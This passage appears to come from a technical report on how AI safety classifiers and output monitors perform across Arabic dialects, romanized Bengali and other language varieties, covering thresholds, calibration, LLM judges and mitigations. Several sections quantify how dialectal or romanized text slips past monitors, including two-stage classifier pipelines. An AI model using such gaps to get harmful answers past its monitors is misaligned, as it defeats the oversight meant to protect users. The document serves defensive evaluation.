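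Local knowledge can also help protect minorities. Tasawong and colleagues describe a request that assumes everyone in Indonesia is Muslim. Existing guards allowed it, although it ignores the country's other religions.

The case against building classifiers around regional norms is that a region has no single set of norms. FanarGuard's policy, by design, does not account for differences between Arab societies, and its three human raters came from two countries, neither of them in the Gulf, where the platform is based. It covers topics such as apostasy, homosexuality and male guardianship, on which the people most affected by a filter may be those who disagree with the majority.

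Under the judges' instructions, which require more than respect, an answer gets only 3 out of 5 if it "balances conflicting values without clear deference to regional norms". In another example from *Fanar 2.0*, a user says their parents disapprove of their way of life and asks whether to keep their distance from them. The answer says it is fine to set boundaries to protect one's mental health. The platform's developers label this answer safe but culturally misaligned. An operator that blocked such answers would deny ordinary advice to people under pressure from their families.

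An operator who ignores FanarGuard's separate cultural score may not fully avoid this, because the judges are also told to consider Arab culture and Islamic values when scoring harmlessness. In *Fanar 2.0*, an answer that agrees to write a song in the style of the Quran counts as both unsafe and misaligned, as does one that explains how to build fake antivirus software to steal data.

IndicGuard has a similar problem with a single label. In its dataset, a Marathi request for help with an essay in favour of British rule in India is marked unsafe, as identity hate. Many Indians would find such an essay offensive, but a history student might have good reason to write one.

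Developers could separate harmlessness from cultural fit by removing culture from the harmlessness instructions and having the judges rescore the data. An operator could then block dangerous answers everywhere and use the cultural score for milder responses, such as asking the assistant for a version that mentions local customs. Choosing raters from several countries, and from religious and other minorities within them, would also show which norms people share.

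## Setting thresholds and comparing errors across varieties

An operator who tests an output classifier mainly in English will probably choose a threshold that suits English. Whether that threshold also suits other varieties depends on the classifier's discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well it ranks harmful answers above harmless ones, which AUC measures. Calibration is how closely its scores match the actual proportion of harmful answers. In a well-calibrated classifier, for example, 80% of the answers scored at 0.8 are harmful. A classifier can discriminate equally well in two varieties even if the proportion of harmful answers among those scored at 0.8 differs between them.

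### One threshold for four varieties

Suppose a classifier scores five harmless and five harmful answers in each of four Arabic varieties. All the scores are invented.

| Variety | Harmless answers | Harmful answers | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.70 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Egyptian | 0.30, 0.45, 0.55, 0.75, 0.88 | 0.65, 0.85, 0.92, 0.96, 0.98 | 0.88 |
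| Arabizi | 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.06, 0.20, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Moroccan | 0.25, 0.35, 0.48, 0.65, 0.75 | 0.15, 0.45, 0.55, 0.60, 0.85 | 0.52 |

The operator tests the classifier in MSA and sets the threshold at 0.50 for everyone.

| Variety | At 0.50: harmless flagged | At 0.50: harmful missed | Own threshold | Harmless flagged | Harmful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.50 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
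| Egyptian | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.80 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Arabizi | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.15 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Moroccan | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.70 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The shared threshold flags too many harmless answers in Egyptian and misses too many harmful ones in Arabizi. Separate thresholds solve both problems, because the classifier ranks answers in these varieties as well as it does in MSA. A separate threshold doesn't help in Moroccan, where a threshold that flags only one harmless answer misses four harmful ones, and a threshold that misses only one harmful answer flags three harmless ones. The classifier needs better training or a better base model for Moroccan, and until then the operator needs reviewers who speak it.

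A classifier can score languages on different scales and also be poor at separating hateful from harmless text. In the eleven-language hate speech experiment by Sabadin and colleagues, the toxicity classifier's typical score for a harmless sentence was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 54% of implicit hate and flagged 42% of harmless sentences in French, compared with 25% and 58% in Portuguese. Separate thresholds would bring the two languages' error rates closer together, but the classifier would still make many errors in both, since its AUC was only 0.53 in French and 0.62 in Portuguese.

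### How well an English threshold carries over

The largest recent test of this is *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which covered many classification tasks, only some of them about safety. It tested 25 language models fine-tuned to give a probability for each possible answer to a question. An application accepts the most likely answer if its probability is above a threshold, and otherwise passes the question to a person or another model. For each model, the researchers chose the threshold at which 95% of the accepted answers in English were correct, then used the same threshold in 13 other languages.

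Only 92.4% of the accepted answers were correct in Arabic and 90.0% in Tamil, so the error rate in Tamil was twice what the operator intended. On average across the 13 languages, accuracy fell by 3.5 points, but the models' confidence fell by only 1.8 points.

New thresholds fixed most of this. With 50 labelled items per language, accuracy on other items rose to 93.7%, and with 200 it reached 94.7%. But the models were worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones outside English, so the stricter thresholds rejected many more answers. The models could accept 85% of their answers in English but only 60% in Tamil. The operator of a safety classifier would similarly need more human review.

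Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, found that safety classifiers also ranked answers less accurately in Southeast Asian languages than in English. They tested 20 models on the same answers in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. AUPRC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was 5.7 points lower on average in the Southeast Asian languages, so no choice of threshold can recover the loss. For Llama Guard 4, AUPRC fell from 88.1 to 77.2.

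The items used to set a threshold should be written or translated by people. Du and colleagues compared human and language-model translations of the same reading test items. In Tamil, accuracy was 15.3 points below English on the human translations but only 6.2 points below on the model's. A threshold set on model-translated text may therefore be too lenient for text that people write.

### Rescaling the scores

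Developers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group predictions by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. A classifier that ranks outputs well can still have a high ECE. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers, but their confidence was less reliable than that of the guard the paper introduces.

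ECE is also a poor way to compare varieties with different amounts of test data. As *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) explains, it comes out higher in smaller groups even when the predictions are equally well calibrated.

A common correction is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every prediction by one number, chosen on labelled data. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports that this reduced one guard's ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%. Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so AUC stays the same. A score of 0.5 also stays at 0.5, because its log-odds are zero. In the invented example, temperature scaling therefore wouldn't change any verdict at the 0.50 threshold, in Egyptian or in Arabizi. To change those verdicts, the operator has to move the threshold or add a constant to the log-odds.

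Some classifiers leave hardly any room to adjust the threshold. The same paper tested a guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. With false positives limited to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

Separate thresholds also require the system to identify each answer's variety, so short and mixed texts cause the same problem as they do for routing.

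### A million answers

Harmful answers are rare in ordinary use, so even a small false-positive rate produces many false alarms. Suppose an assistant writes a million answers in each of two varieties, and 0.1% of them are harmful.

| | Variety the classifier handles well | Variety it handles badly |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 40% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 5% |
| Harmful answers caught (of 1,000) | 900 | 400 |
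| Harmful answers missed | 100 | 600 |
| Harmless answers flagged (of 999,000) | 9,990 | 49,950 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8.3% | 0.8% |

The classifier flags about 11 harmless answers for each harmful one it catches in the first variety, and about 125 in the second. A reviewer who reads 100 flagged answers would find about eight harmful ones in the first variety and probably one or none in the second. If the system blocks flagged answers automatically, nearly 50,000 users of the second variety lose a harmless answer.

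A typical benchmark would hide most of this difference. If half of the test answers were harmful, 99% of the flags would be correct in the first variety and 89% in the second. Averaging over all traffic would also hide it. If 95% of the answers were in the first variety and 5% in the second, overall recall would be 87.5% and the false-positive rate 1.2%.

Even in the first variety, the threshold may be too low for automatic blocking. At 90% recall, the false-positive rate would have to be 0.09% for half of the flags to be correct.

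### Why the gap between best and worst misleads

Chance alone creates a gap between the best and worst error rates an operator measures across several varieties, and the gap is large when the tests are small. This makes the gap an unreliable summary of the results, although it is the obvious one.

Suppose the true error rate is 10% in every variety and the test has 100 cases for each. The measured rate in one variety then has a standard deviation of

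√(0.10 × 0.90 / 100) = 3 percentage points.

The highest and lowest of ten such measurements are about 3.1 standard deviations apart on average, so the expected gap is a little over 9 points. Sabadin and colleagues simulated this 20,000 times and found an average gap of 9.2 points. The table shows more of their results in percentage points, and the true gap is zero in every cell.

| Varieties compared | 50 cases each | 100 cases each | 200 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
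|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

Testing four times as many cases per variety only halves the gap that chance alone produces between the highest and lowest measured error rates, and testing more varieties widens it. A company that extends its test from five dialects to twenty could therefore appear to treat people less equally even though its classifier has not changed.

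The usual way to attach an interval to such a figure is the bootstrap, which resamples the test data and recalculates the gap each time, but it works badly here. The gap can't be negative, so in the simulations the 95% interval never included the true gap when that gap was zero. When the true gap was 10 points, the interval included it only 64–76% of the time.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, explain the problem more generally. They show that several common measures of the differences between groups are too high on average, especially when some groups are small. For the variance between groups, the excess has a simple form:

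expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance.

With 100 cases per variety and a 10% error rate, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so the sampling variance is 9. If the measured variance between varieties is 13, subtracting the sampling variance gives an estimated true variance of 4, or a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 3.6. Resampling the data adds sampling noise a second time, so Lum and colleagues subtract a second correction when they calculate intervals. On a real income dataset, the differences between groups were significant under the uncorrected measures but not under the corrected one.

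### Testing whether a gap is real

A permutation test shows how large a gap between the highest and lowest error rates chance alone would produce in the operator's data. The operator pools the results from all varieties, each marked right or wrong, and randomly reassigns them, keeping the number of cases in each variety the same. This breaks any link between variety and error, so any gap that remains is due to chance. After several thousand shuffles, the p-value is the share that produced a gap at least as large as the real one. With ten varieties, 100 cases each and a 10% error rate, the gap would have to exceed roughly 13 percentage points for p to fall below 0.05.

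Test cases that come from the same template aren't independent, so the shuffling has to keep them together. In the eleven-language experiment, implicit hate had so few templates that the gap expected by chance was about 1.7 times as large as it would be for independent cases. The larger Qwen3Guard flagged between 20% and 31% of harmless sentences, depending on the language. That gap of 11.2 points is not evidence of unequal treatment, because chance would produce a gap of 11.6 points. The share of hate it missed differed by 68.6 points across languages, compared with 23.5 expected by chance, so that difference is real.

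A small p-value shows that the varieties differ, but the operator also needs to know how bad the worst one is. For a single error rate, Sabadin and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which contains every true rate that is reasonably compatible with the result. If *p* is the measured rate and *n* the number of cases, the 95% interval is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

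| Result | Rate | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 errors in 50 | 0% | 0% to 7.1% |
| 10 errors in 100 | 10% | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| 2 errors in 200 | 1% | 0.3% to 3.6% |
| 10 errors in 1,000 | 1% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

The simpler textbook interval would run from 0% to 0% in the first row, wrongly implying that 50 correct verdicts prove the classifier never fails. Wilson intervals are also wide for some published dialect results. In BanglaVeilGuard's test with TigerLLM, 17 of 28 harmless dialectal requests (60.7%) were refused, and the interval runs from 42% to 76%. The third row shows that 200 harmless answers are too few to set a threshold for a false-positive rate of 1%.

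### How many test cases each variety needs

Sabadin and colleagues also used simulations to estimate how large a test must be to detect a single variety with a higher error rate when the rate in the others is 10%. About 200 cases per variety are enough to detect a rate 10 points higher in four out of five tests. About 800 are needed to detect a rate 5 points higher. These sample sizes are nearly the same whether the test covers 5, 10 or 20 varieties.

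These sample sizes apply to each error rate separately, because measuring the miss rate requires harmful answers and measuring the false-positive rate requires harmless ones. A test of ten varieties therefore needs at least 4,000 labelled answers, or 16,000 to detect the smaller difference. Reporting separate results for each category of harm would multiply these totals again.

Operators can't get enough harmful answers by sampling their traffic at random. If 0.1% of answers are harmful, they would have to read about 200,000 answers in a dialect to find 200 harmful ones. They need other ways to collect likely harmful answers, such as having speakers write requests designed to produce them. If they select answers with the classifier they are testing, they will underestimate its miss rate.

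### Checking a judge before trusting its labels

Labelling thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so many developers use a language model as a judge. In a joint test, AI safety institutes and government offices from several countries found that such a judge's accuracy can vary widely between languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*). Two open models answered risky requests in ten languages, a third model judged the answers, and people working for the institutes checked its verdicts.

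The judge and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on 5% or less in Kiswahili and Malay. A developer can't assume that a judge works well in a language just because it has plenty of data. Most languages had few annotators, so differences between annotators may explain some of the variation. The disagreements most often arose over answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. The judge often accepted these, and they are among the answers an output classifier most needs to catch.

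Many studies that use a language model as a judge do not check its judgments in the languages where checking matters most. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines 33 papers in which language models judge text in several languages or in an under-resourced one. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. Eight papers report no check.

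A useful check requires speakers of each variety to label a sample under the judge's written policy without seeing its verdicts. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), two native speakers per language used the judge's guidelines, and kappa for safe versus unsafe was between 0.81 and 0.84 in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar kappa of 0.80 to 0.83 over ten languages. But it used only 30 answers per language, and native speakers rated only the Chinese, Thai and Bengali ones. For most of the other languages, including Swahili and Javanese, the evaluators relied on Google Translate, so the overall kappa is weak evidence for any of those languages.

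#### Correcting the judge's count

The sample also shows which kind of error the judge makes, and this can change the conclusion. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that dates from 1978. Applied to harmful answers, it is

true harmful share = (share flagged − *f*) / (*r* − *f*),

where *r* is the judge's recall and *f* its false-positive rate, both measured against human labels. The numbers below are invented.

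| Variety | Flagged by the judge | Recall | False-positive rate | Corrected harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | 5% | 90% | 2% | 3.4% |
| Moroccan | 4% | 60% | 1% | 5.1% |

The assistant seems safer in Moroccan, but after correction it is less safe there, because the judge misses 40% of the harmful Moroccan answers.

The corrected harmful share is uncertain because the error rates used to calculate it are themselves estimates. Suppose the 1% false-positive rate comes from two false alarms among 200 harmless Moroccan answers. The true rate could then be anywhere from 0.3% to 3.6%, and the corrected harmful share anywhere from about 6.2% down to 0.8%. Lee and colleagues give an example where about 200 human labels are enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide, but an interval of that size is far too wide when only a few percent of the answers are harmful.

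A correction measured in Modern Standard Arabic shouldn't be applied to Moroccan Arabic without justification. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against sharing one correction between models in this way, and the same reasoning applies to varieties. The paper reports that when the judge was close to chance on one model's answers, several correction methods ranked the worse model higher with high confidence.

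#### Can the judge replace an annotator?

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical test of whether a judge can replace one human annotator. Each answer needs labels from at least three people. The test replaces one of three human labels per answer with the judge's and measures how much agreement falls, repeating this on thousands of random samples. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. If the annotators' agreement is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so agreement with the judge included must stay reliably above 0.56.

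Omar and colleagues tried 18 language models on 20 datasets. The models passed the test in 35% of the combinations with a standard prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each. A model used as a judge can pass against a mixed group of annotators even if it disagrees with a small part of the group, so the researchers suggest running the test separately for each group. For Arabic, three Moroccans would label Moroccan answers, three Egyptians would label Egyptian ones, and so on.

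About 100 answers, with 300 human labels in total, are often enough to check a judge in one variety. One speaker could label a whole test set of 200 harmful and 200 harmless answers with 400 labels, only 100 more than the check requires. A judge therefore saves little work on test sets, and developers may as well use human labels for them. A judge that passes the check is more useful for training data, where a developer may need tens of thousands of labels in each variety.

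## What this means for monitors on frontier models

Most of the evidence on dialect and romanized text comes from open guard models and small language models. Frontier models, the most capable systems, have their own monitors, which may be better. The argument that these monitors share the weakness has four premises.

1. People write to frontier models in dialect and romanized text.
2. The models reply in the same form, and well enough for a harmful answer to be useful.
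3. Output monitors make more errors on those replies.
4. The models' own refusals don't make up for these errors.

If all four are true, people who write in these forms are more likely to receive a harmful answer, and the safeguards against deliberate misuse are weaker there too.

### Who writes to assistants this way

There is good evidence that people use dialectal and romanized text in private messages, but little evidence that they use it with chatbots. Keleg and colleagues found that Arabic speakers still text each other in Arabizi, but these speakers may write differently to a chatbot.

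People typed the harmless AraSafe prompts into a web interface, and nearly all of them appear in the ArGuard competition with the label MSA. This could mean that people address a chatbot more formally than a friend. But AraSafe's own labels distinguish several regions, so the organizers may instead have given all these prompts the same label.

The argument holds even if the share is small, because it concerns how well each user is protected. The share affects how much a company should spend on the problem.

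### What form the reply takes

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Claude typically responds in the language of the user's input, and the quality varies by language. That statement doesn't cover dialects or scripts. A request in Moroccan Arabizi might get a reply in Arabizi, in Moroccan Arabic in Arabic script, in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) or in French. There seem to be no published counts of how often frontier models reply in each.

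The news-style Bengali answers in the study by Islam and colleagues showed that models match a user's style within a language. This makes it plausible that models also match dialect and script, but it isn't direct evidence that they do.

If models often reply in standard script, the problem shrinks. PolyGuard missed 16.2% of severe prompts in Bengali script and 44.5% of the same prompts in romanized form. Suppose its miss rates on answers were the same, and that a share *q* of romanized requests got a romanized reply. Then

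miss rate = *q* × 44.5% + (1 − *q*) × 16.2%.

If half of the replies were romanized, the monitor would miss 30% of the harmful ones. If only a tenth were romanized, it would miss 19%, which is not much more than it misses among replies in Bengali script.

A standard reply doesn't remove the problem entirely, because the monitor still reads the romanized request as context. A monitor that has learned to rely on the request, as HaloGuard 2.0 did at first, may misjudge a standard reply. Some people also need a reply in Latin letters because they can't read the other script.

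The second half of the premise, that the answers are good enough to be useful, holds only for some models. Command A+ and TigerLLM, for example, often seemed not to understand romanized Bengali, and the models that Islam and colleagues tested gave fewer fully harmful answers to casual Bengali than to English. But any protection that comes from poor comprehension is accidental, and better models will probably lose it. Harmful answers also don't have to be fluent, since a dose or a list of steps is useful even in awkward Arabizi.

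### What developers disclose about their monitors

Anthropic introduced its constitutional classifiers in 2025. The constitution is a list of plain-language rules that define what the classifiers should allow and block. Language models write examples of both, which are varied and translated into other languages, and the classifiers are trained on the result. In a 2026 successor, a probe, a small classifier that uses the assistant's internal state, first checks every exchange using little compute. A stronger classifier then checks the exchanges the probe flags as suspicious.

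Translated examples help with other languages, but unless the developers also add dialect and romanized spelling, the classifiers may have seen little of either.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as having strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 is the same model with looser safeguards for approved organizations. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports the cyber classifiers' recall as a single figure across all categories of cyber harm. The classifiers scored as high as that test allows, but a single figure can't show how well they work in Arabic.

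According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI combines refusals learned in training, classifiers around the model, and detection after the fact. With GPT-5.6, the company added classifiers that read the model's internal activations. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) groups its safety and robustness tests by type of harm or attack and has no heading for languages. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) similarly groups the model's dangerous capabilities by subject, such as biology and cybersecurity.

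OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* includes a multilingual test of the company's open reasoning classifier. The test uses MMMLU, a set of exam questions professionally translated into 14 languages. A good score shows that the classifier understands a language, but not that it can tell harmful text from harmless text in that language.

Google publishes a little about language, though not by dialect. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives one number for an automated safety test "across multiple languages", the change since the previous model. That number can't show how safe either model is in any one language. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) divides its tests of what the misuse safeguards cover into cybersecurity and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm). According to the *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026), Google expands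 products around the world in phases to allow time for safety work on different languages and regions.

There seem to be no published miss rates or false-positive rates by dialect or script for any of the three companies' output classifiers. The companies may well measure these rates internally, so the lack of published figures isn't evidence that the monitors are weak.

Overall figures can hide a problem in a small group. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update cut biology "fallbacks" by about 85%. A fallback is a switch to a less capable model after a biology-related query, and before the update many of them followed everyday health questions. If 2% of the fallbacks had come from romanized questions and the update removed none of those, a cut of 86.7% in the rest would still give an overall cut of 85%.

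### Would a stronger monitor close the gap?

The monitors on frontier models are probably better than the open guards in the published tests, and there is some evidence that stronger models handle dialectal and romanized text better. Gemma 4 missed hardly any more unsafe prompts in romanized Bengali than in Bengali script, while Command A+ missed far more when the Bengali was romanized. In MuDAS, GPT-5.6 Terra did best on comments in Moroccan Arabic, the dialect on which MARBERT did worst.

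But a larger classifier didn't help much in every language. In nine languages, the larger Qwen3Guard separated implicit hate from harmless sentences far better than the small one did, but in Arabic it was hardly better.

A company also might not run its best monitor on every answer. OpenAI describes its internal reasoning classifier, Safety Reasoner, as slow and expensive, so it uses smaller, faster classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner assesses. Anthropic's two-stage design raises the same issue. If the small classifier forwards 95% of harmful answers in standard text but only 60% of those in romanized text, and the strong one catches 95% of what it receives in both, the full system catches about 90% of harmful answers in standard text and 57% in romanized text.

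| | Standard text | Romanized text |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Forwarded by the small classifier | 950 | 600 |
| Caught by the strong classifier | about 900 | 570 |

Even a perfect second stage would catch only 600 of the romanized answers. The small classifier limits what the whole system can catch, so developers need to test it separately in each form.

Another objection is that a model's dialect is more regular than people's. People spell the same Arabizi word in several ways, while a single model may mostly use one spelling. An output monitor processes the model's spelling, so it should have an easier task than a filter on users' requests.

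But regular spelling helps only a monitor trained on it. PolyGuard missed most of the unsafe romanized prompts in BanglaShield, although their spelling was probably very regular, while the small MuRIL classifier did well after training on such text. This suggests that a developer could remedy this fairly cheaply by having the assistant write the romanized training answers and asking speakers of the language to label them. The developer would have to repeat this if a new version of the assistant spelled words differently.

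### Technical content and internal probes

Dangerous technical content may look much the same in every language. Program code doesn't change when the explanation around it is in Egyptian Arabic, and chemical formulas and the scientific names of microbes hardly change. Romanized text may make technical words easier to spot, because writers can keep English terms in their usual spelling.

This objection is strongest for cybersecurity and biology, where Fable 5.2's safeguards are concentrated, and weaker for fraud, threats, self-harm and drugs. A message meant to trick a bank customer contains no code, and drugs often have local names such as *yaba*. The gap between varieties is therefore probably small for answers that are mostly code and larger for answers in everyday words.

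Probes may also depend less on script than separate classifiers. If a model can write a clear answer in Moroccan Arabizi, it presumably represents the meaning of that answer internally, regardless of the script. A probe can use this representation directly, as OmniGuard does.

The clearest failures of such probes may matter least. The English-trained probes that Oppong and colleagues tested often failed on Twi, but the models' Twi answers were so poor that few could have helped anyone do harm.

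However, a model that understands a language may still fail to distinguish safe from unsafe text in it. For example, Mistral gave a fluent but harmful answer in Swahili, and Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard failed on implicit hate in Arabic. None of these tests used a probe on a frontier model, so they are weak evidence either way.

A developer could settle the question by having speakers write the same 200 harmful and 200 harmless answers in MSA, Moroccan Arabic and Moroccan Arabizi, then running the probe on all of them. If the AUC for a form was the same as for MSA, a separate threshold would be enough, but if it was lower, the probe would need training examples in that form.

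### How far the models' own refusals help

Monitors matter less if the model rarely gives harmful answers. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 for this with requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, including Arabic and Hindi. It ran the test without the production classifiers, so the results reflect the model's own behaviour.

Anthropic publishes only the combined failure rate for all seven languages. If each language had the same number of requests and all the failures were in one language, that language's failure rate would be seven times the combined rate, the highest it could be.

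| Setting | Harmful answers, all languages | Most possible in one language | Harmless requests refused, all languages | Most possible in one language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API, no added instructions | 5.33% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| The claude.ai app | 0.47% | 3.3% | 0.34% | 2.4% |

The app's results are reassuring for all seven languages. Its standing instructions to the model reduced the rate of harmful answers to less than a tenth of the rate on the API, which other companies use to build on the model. The API's overall rate could hide a much higher rate in one language, though there is no evidence that it does. Anthropic lists the languages but no dialects or scripts, so these results don't apply to Moroccan Arabic or romanized Hindi.

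An output monitor can easily miss many of Fable 5.1's failures. In these, the model refused the explicit request and then gave related practical details, most often about illegal drugs. Anthropic graded these answers strictly, and many of them discouraged drug use. The automatic judge in the joint test by several countries' safety institutes often accepted similar answers.

Zaghouani and colleagues also found few unsafe answers in Arabic, though their automatic judge probably missed many. But a low rate of harmful answers reduces the absolute gap between varieties, not the relative one. The table combines each model's rate of harmful answers with PolyGuard's miss rates for severe prompts. It assumes that PolyGuard would miss the same share of harmful answers as of severe prompts, and that the model and the guard fail independently.

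| Model and written form | Model answers harmfully | Monitor misses it | Harmful answer reaches the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, Bengali script | 44.2% | 16.2% | 7.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, romanized | 53.0% | 44.5% | 23.6% |
| A model with a rate of 0.47%, Bengali script | 0.47% | 16.2% | 0.08% |
| A model with a rate of 0.47%, romanized | 0.47% | 44.5% | 0.21% |

The 0.47% is Fable 5.1's overall rate on claude.ai, applied to both forms for illustration. With such a model, only 21 in 10,000 harmful romanized requests would succeed, but that is still almost three times as many as in Bengali script.

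It is probably too optimistic to assume that the monitor and the model's own refusals fail independently. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers increasingly combine several safeguards so that the failure of one does less damage. This works best when the safeguards fail on different texts. If a model answers a request because it doesn't recognize a local word for a drug, a monitor with similar training data may not recognize the word either. If the monitor missed 80% of the romanized answers that got past the model's refusals, 0.38% of the harmful requests would succeed instead of 0.21%.

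Refusals can also change from one version of a model to the next. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a biology test that outside testers ran on several versions of the model. An early version rarely refused when the classifiers around it were switched off. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request, as did all versions with the full production safeguards. The finding isn't about language, but it shows why a monitor has to work even when the model usually refuses. The same failure to refuse would be more serious if the request were in dialectal or romanized text that the monitor classifies poorly.

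The argument is therefore plausible but incomplete. The best-supported part is that monitors err more on romanized text, though the direct evidence comes from open guard models classifying prompts. The least certain part is how often frontier models reply in romanized text, which a company could quickly measure from its own traffic.

### Four ways to respond

An operator who finds such a gap can retrain the main monitor on all the forms. Until then, or if retraining isn't enough, they have four other options. The table compares these on a million romanized answers, of which 1,000 are harmful. The figures are invented, but the assumptions are consistent with results for open guard models.

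| Response | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers flagged | Extra cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing monitor only | 550 | 20,000 | None | None |
| Specialized classifier instead | 800 | 30,000 | A small model and labelled answers | Almost none |
| Both, flagging if either one does | 910 | 49,000 | The same | Almost none |
| Translate, then use the existing monitor | 720 | 20,000 | Writing every answer a second time | At least a sentence |
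| Human review of 20,000 uncertain answers | 650 | 20,000 | 333 hours of reading | Minutes or more |
| Reply only in the standard script | 850 | 20,000 | None for the operator | None |

The existing monitor has a recall of 55% on romanized text and 85% on standard text, with a false-positive rate of 2% on both.

#### A second classifier

A specialized classifier with 80% recall and a 3% false-positive rate catches 250 more harmful answers than the existing monitor and flags about 10,000 more harmless ones. Flagging every answer that either one flags catches another 110 harmful answers but adds over 19,000 false alarms, about 176 for each extra harmful answer caught. This estimate assumes that their errors are independent, so the real gain would probably be smaller. The specialized classifier alone is the better choice, except perhaps for the most severe harms.

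Computing costs are low, since the classifier can be a small encoder that runs alongside the existing monitor. The main expense is having speakers label answers.

A company with a two-stage system could instead send romanized answers directly to its strong classifier. If that classifier normally checks 5% of traffic and 1% of answers are romanized, it would then check only about 6%. This is practical for fully romanized text, but dialects in Arabic script are harder to identify.

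#### Translation before judging

The 72% recall in the table assumes that 80% of the translations are good, and that the monitor catches 85% of harmful answers when the translation is good and 20% when it isn't. Translation can therefore help a weak monitor, but it can't raise the monitor's recall to the level it reaches on text originally written in the standard form.

Translation also adds a delay, and it is expensive because the translator writes as much text as the assistant did. At Anthropic's customer prices for Fable 5.2 ($8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens), translating a million answers of 500 tokens each would cost about $24,000. A small translation model would be far cheaper but make more mistakes. Translation is better suited to checking answers afterwards, when a delay does no harm.

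#### Human review

In the table, reviewers read the 20,000 answers that scored just below the threshold, at one minute each, and find 100 harmful ones. This would take one person who knows the dialect about two months of full-time work. Users won't wait that long, so the operator would have to let the answers through and act later. OpenAI sometimes runs its reasoning classifier in the background like this, and can still intervene if the classifier finds something unsafe.

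Reviewers who see only uncertain answers may miss harmful ones, because a monitor that doesn't know a word may give a harmful answer a very low score. If uncertain answers are held back until someone has read them, most of those delayed may be harmless, as with BanglaVeilGuard's review rule. Reviewers' time is probably better used to label training and test answers, which improves later verdicts.

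A stronger model can take the reviewer's place in some cases. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* suggests using Gemini as an additional filter for complex cases that the other layers might miss. The model is faster than a human reviewer, but the operator still has to test it in each variety.

#### Restricting unsupported forms

The easiest option is to instruct the assistant to reply in the standard script even when the request is romanized. The monitor handles such replies better, as long as the romanized request doesn't cause it to misclassify them. But someone who speaks Moroccan Arabic and never learned Arabic script couldn't read the replies, and others would find Modern Standard Arabic stiff or hard to follow.

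Refusing romanized requests altogether is much worse. In the table's example, it would withhold 999,000 harmless answers to stop 1,000 harmful ones.

It makes more sense for the operator to require the standard script only on the few topics where a harmful answer would be most dangerous, and to explain why to the user. The operator could instead send those requests to a less capable model, as Anthropic does with some biology questions, so that users still get a reply in the form they chose. Either way, the system must recognize the topic of a romanized request, so the operator should first test whether it can.
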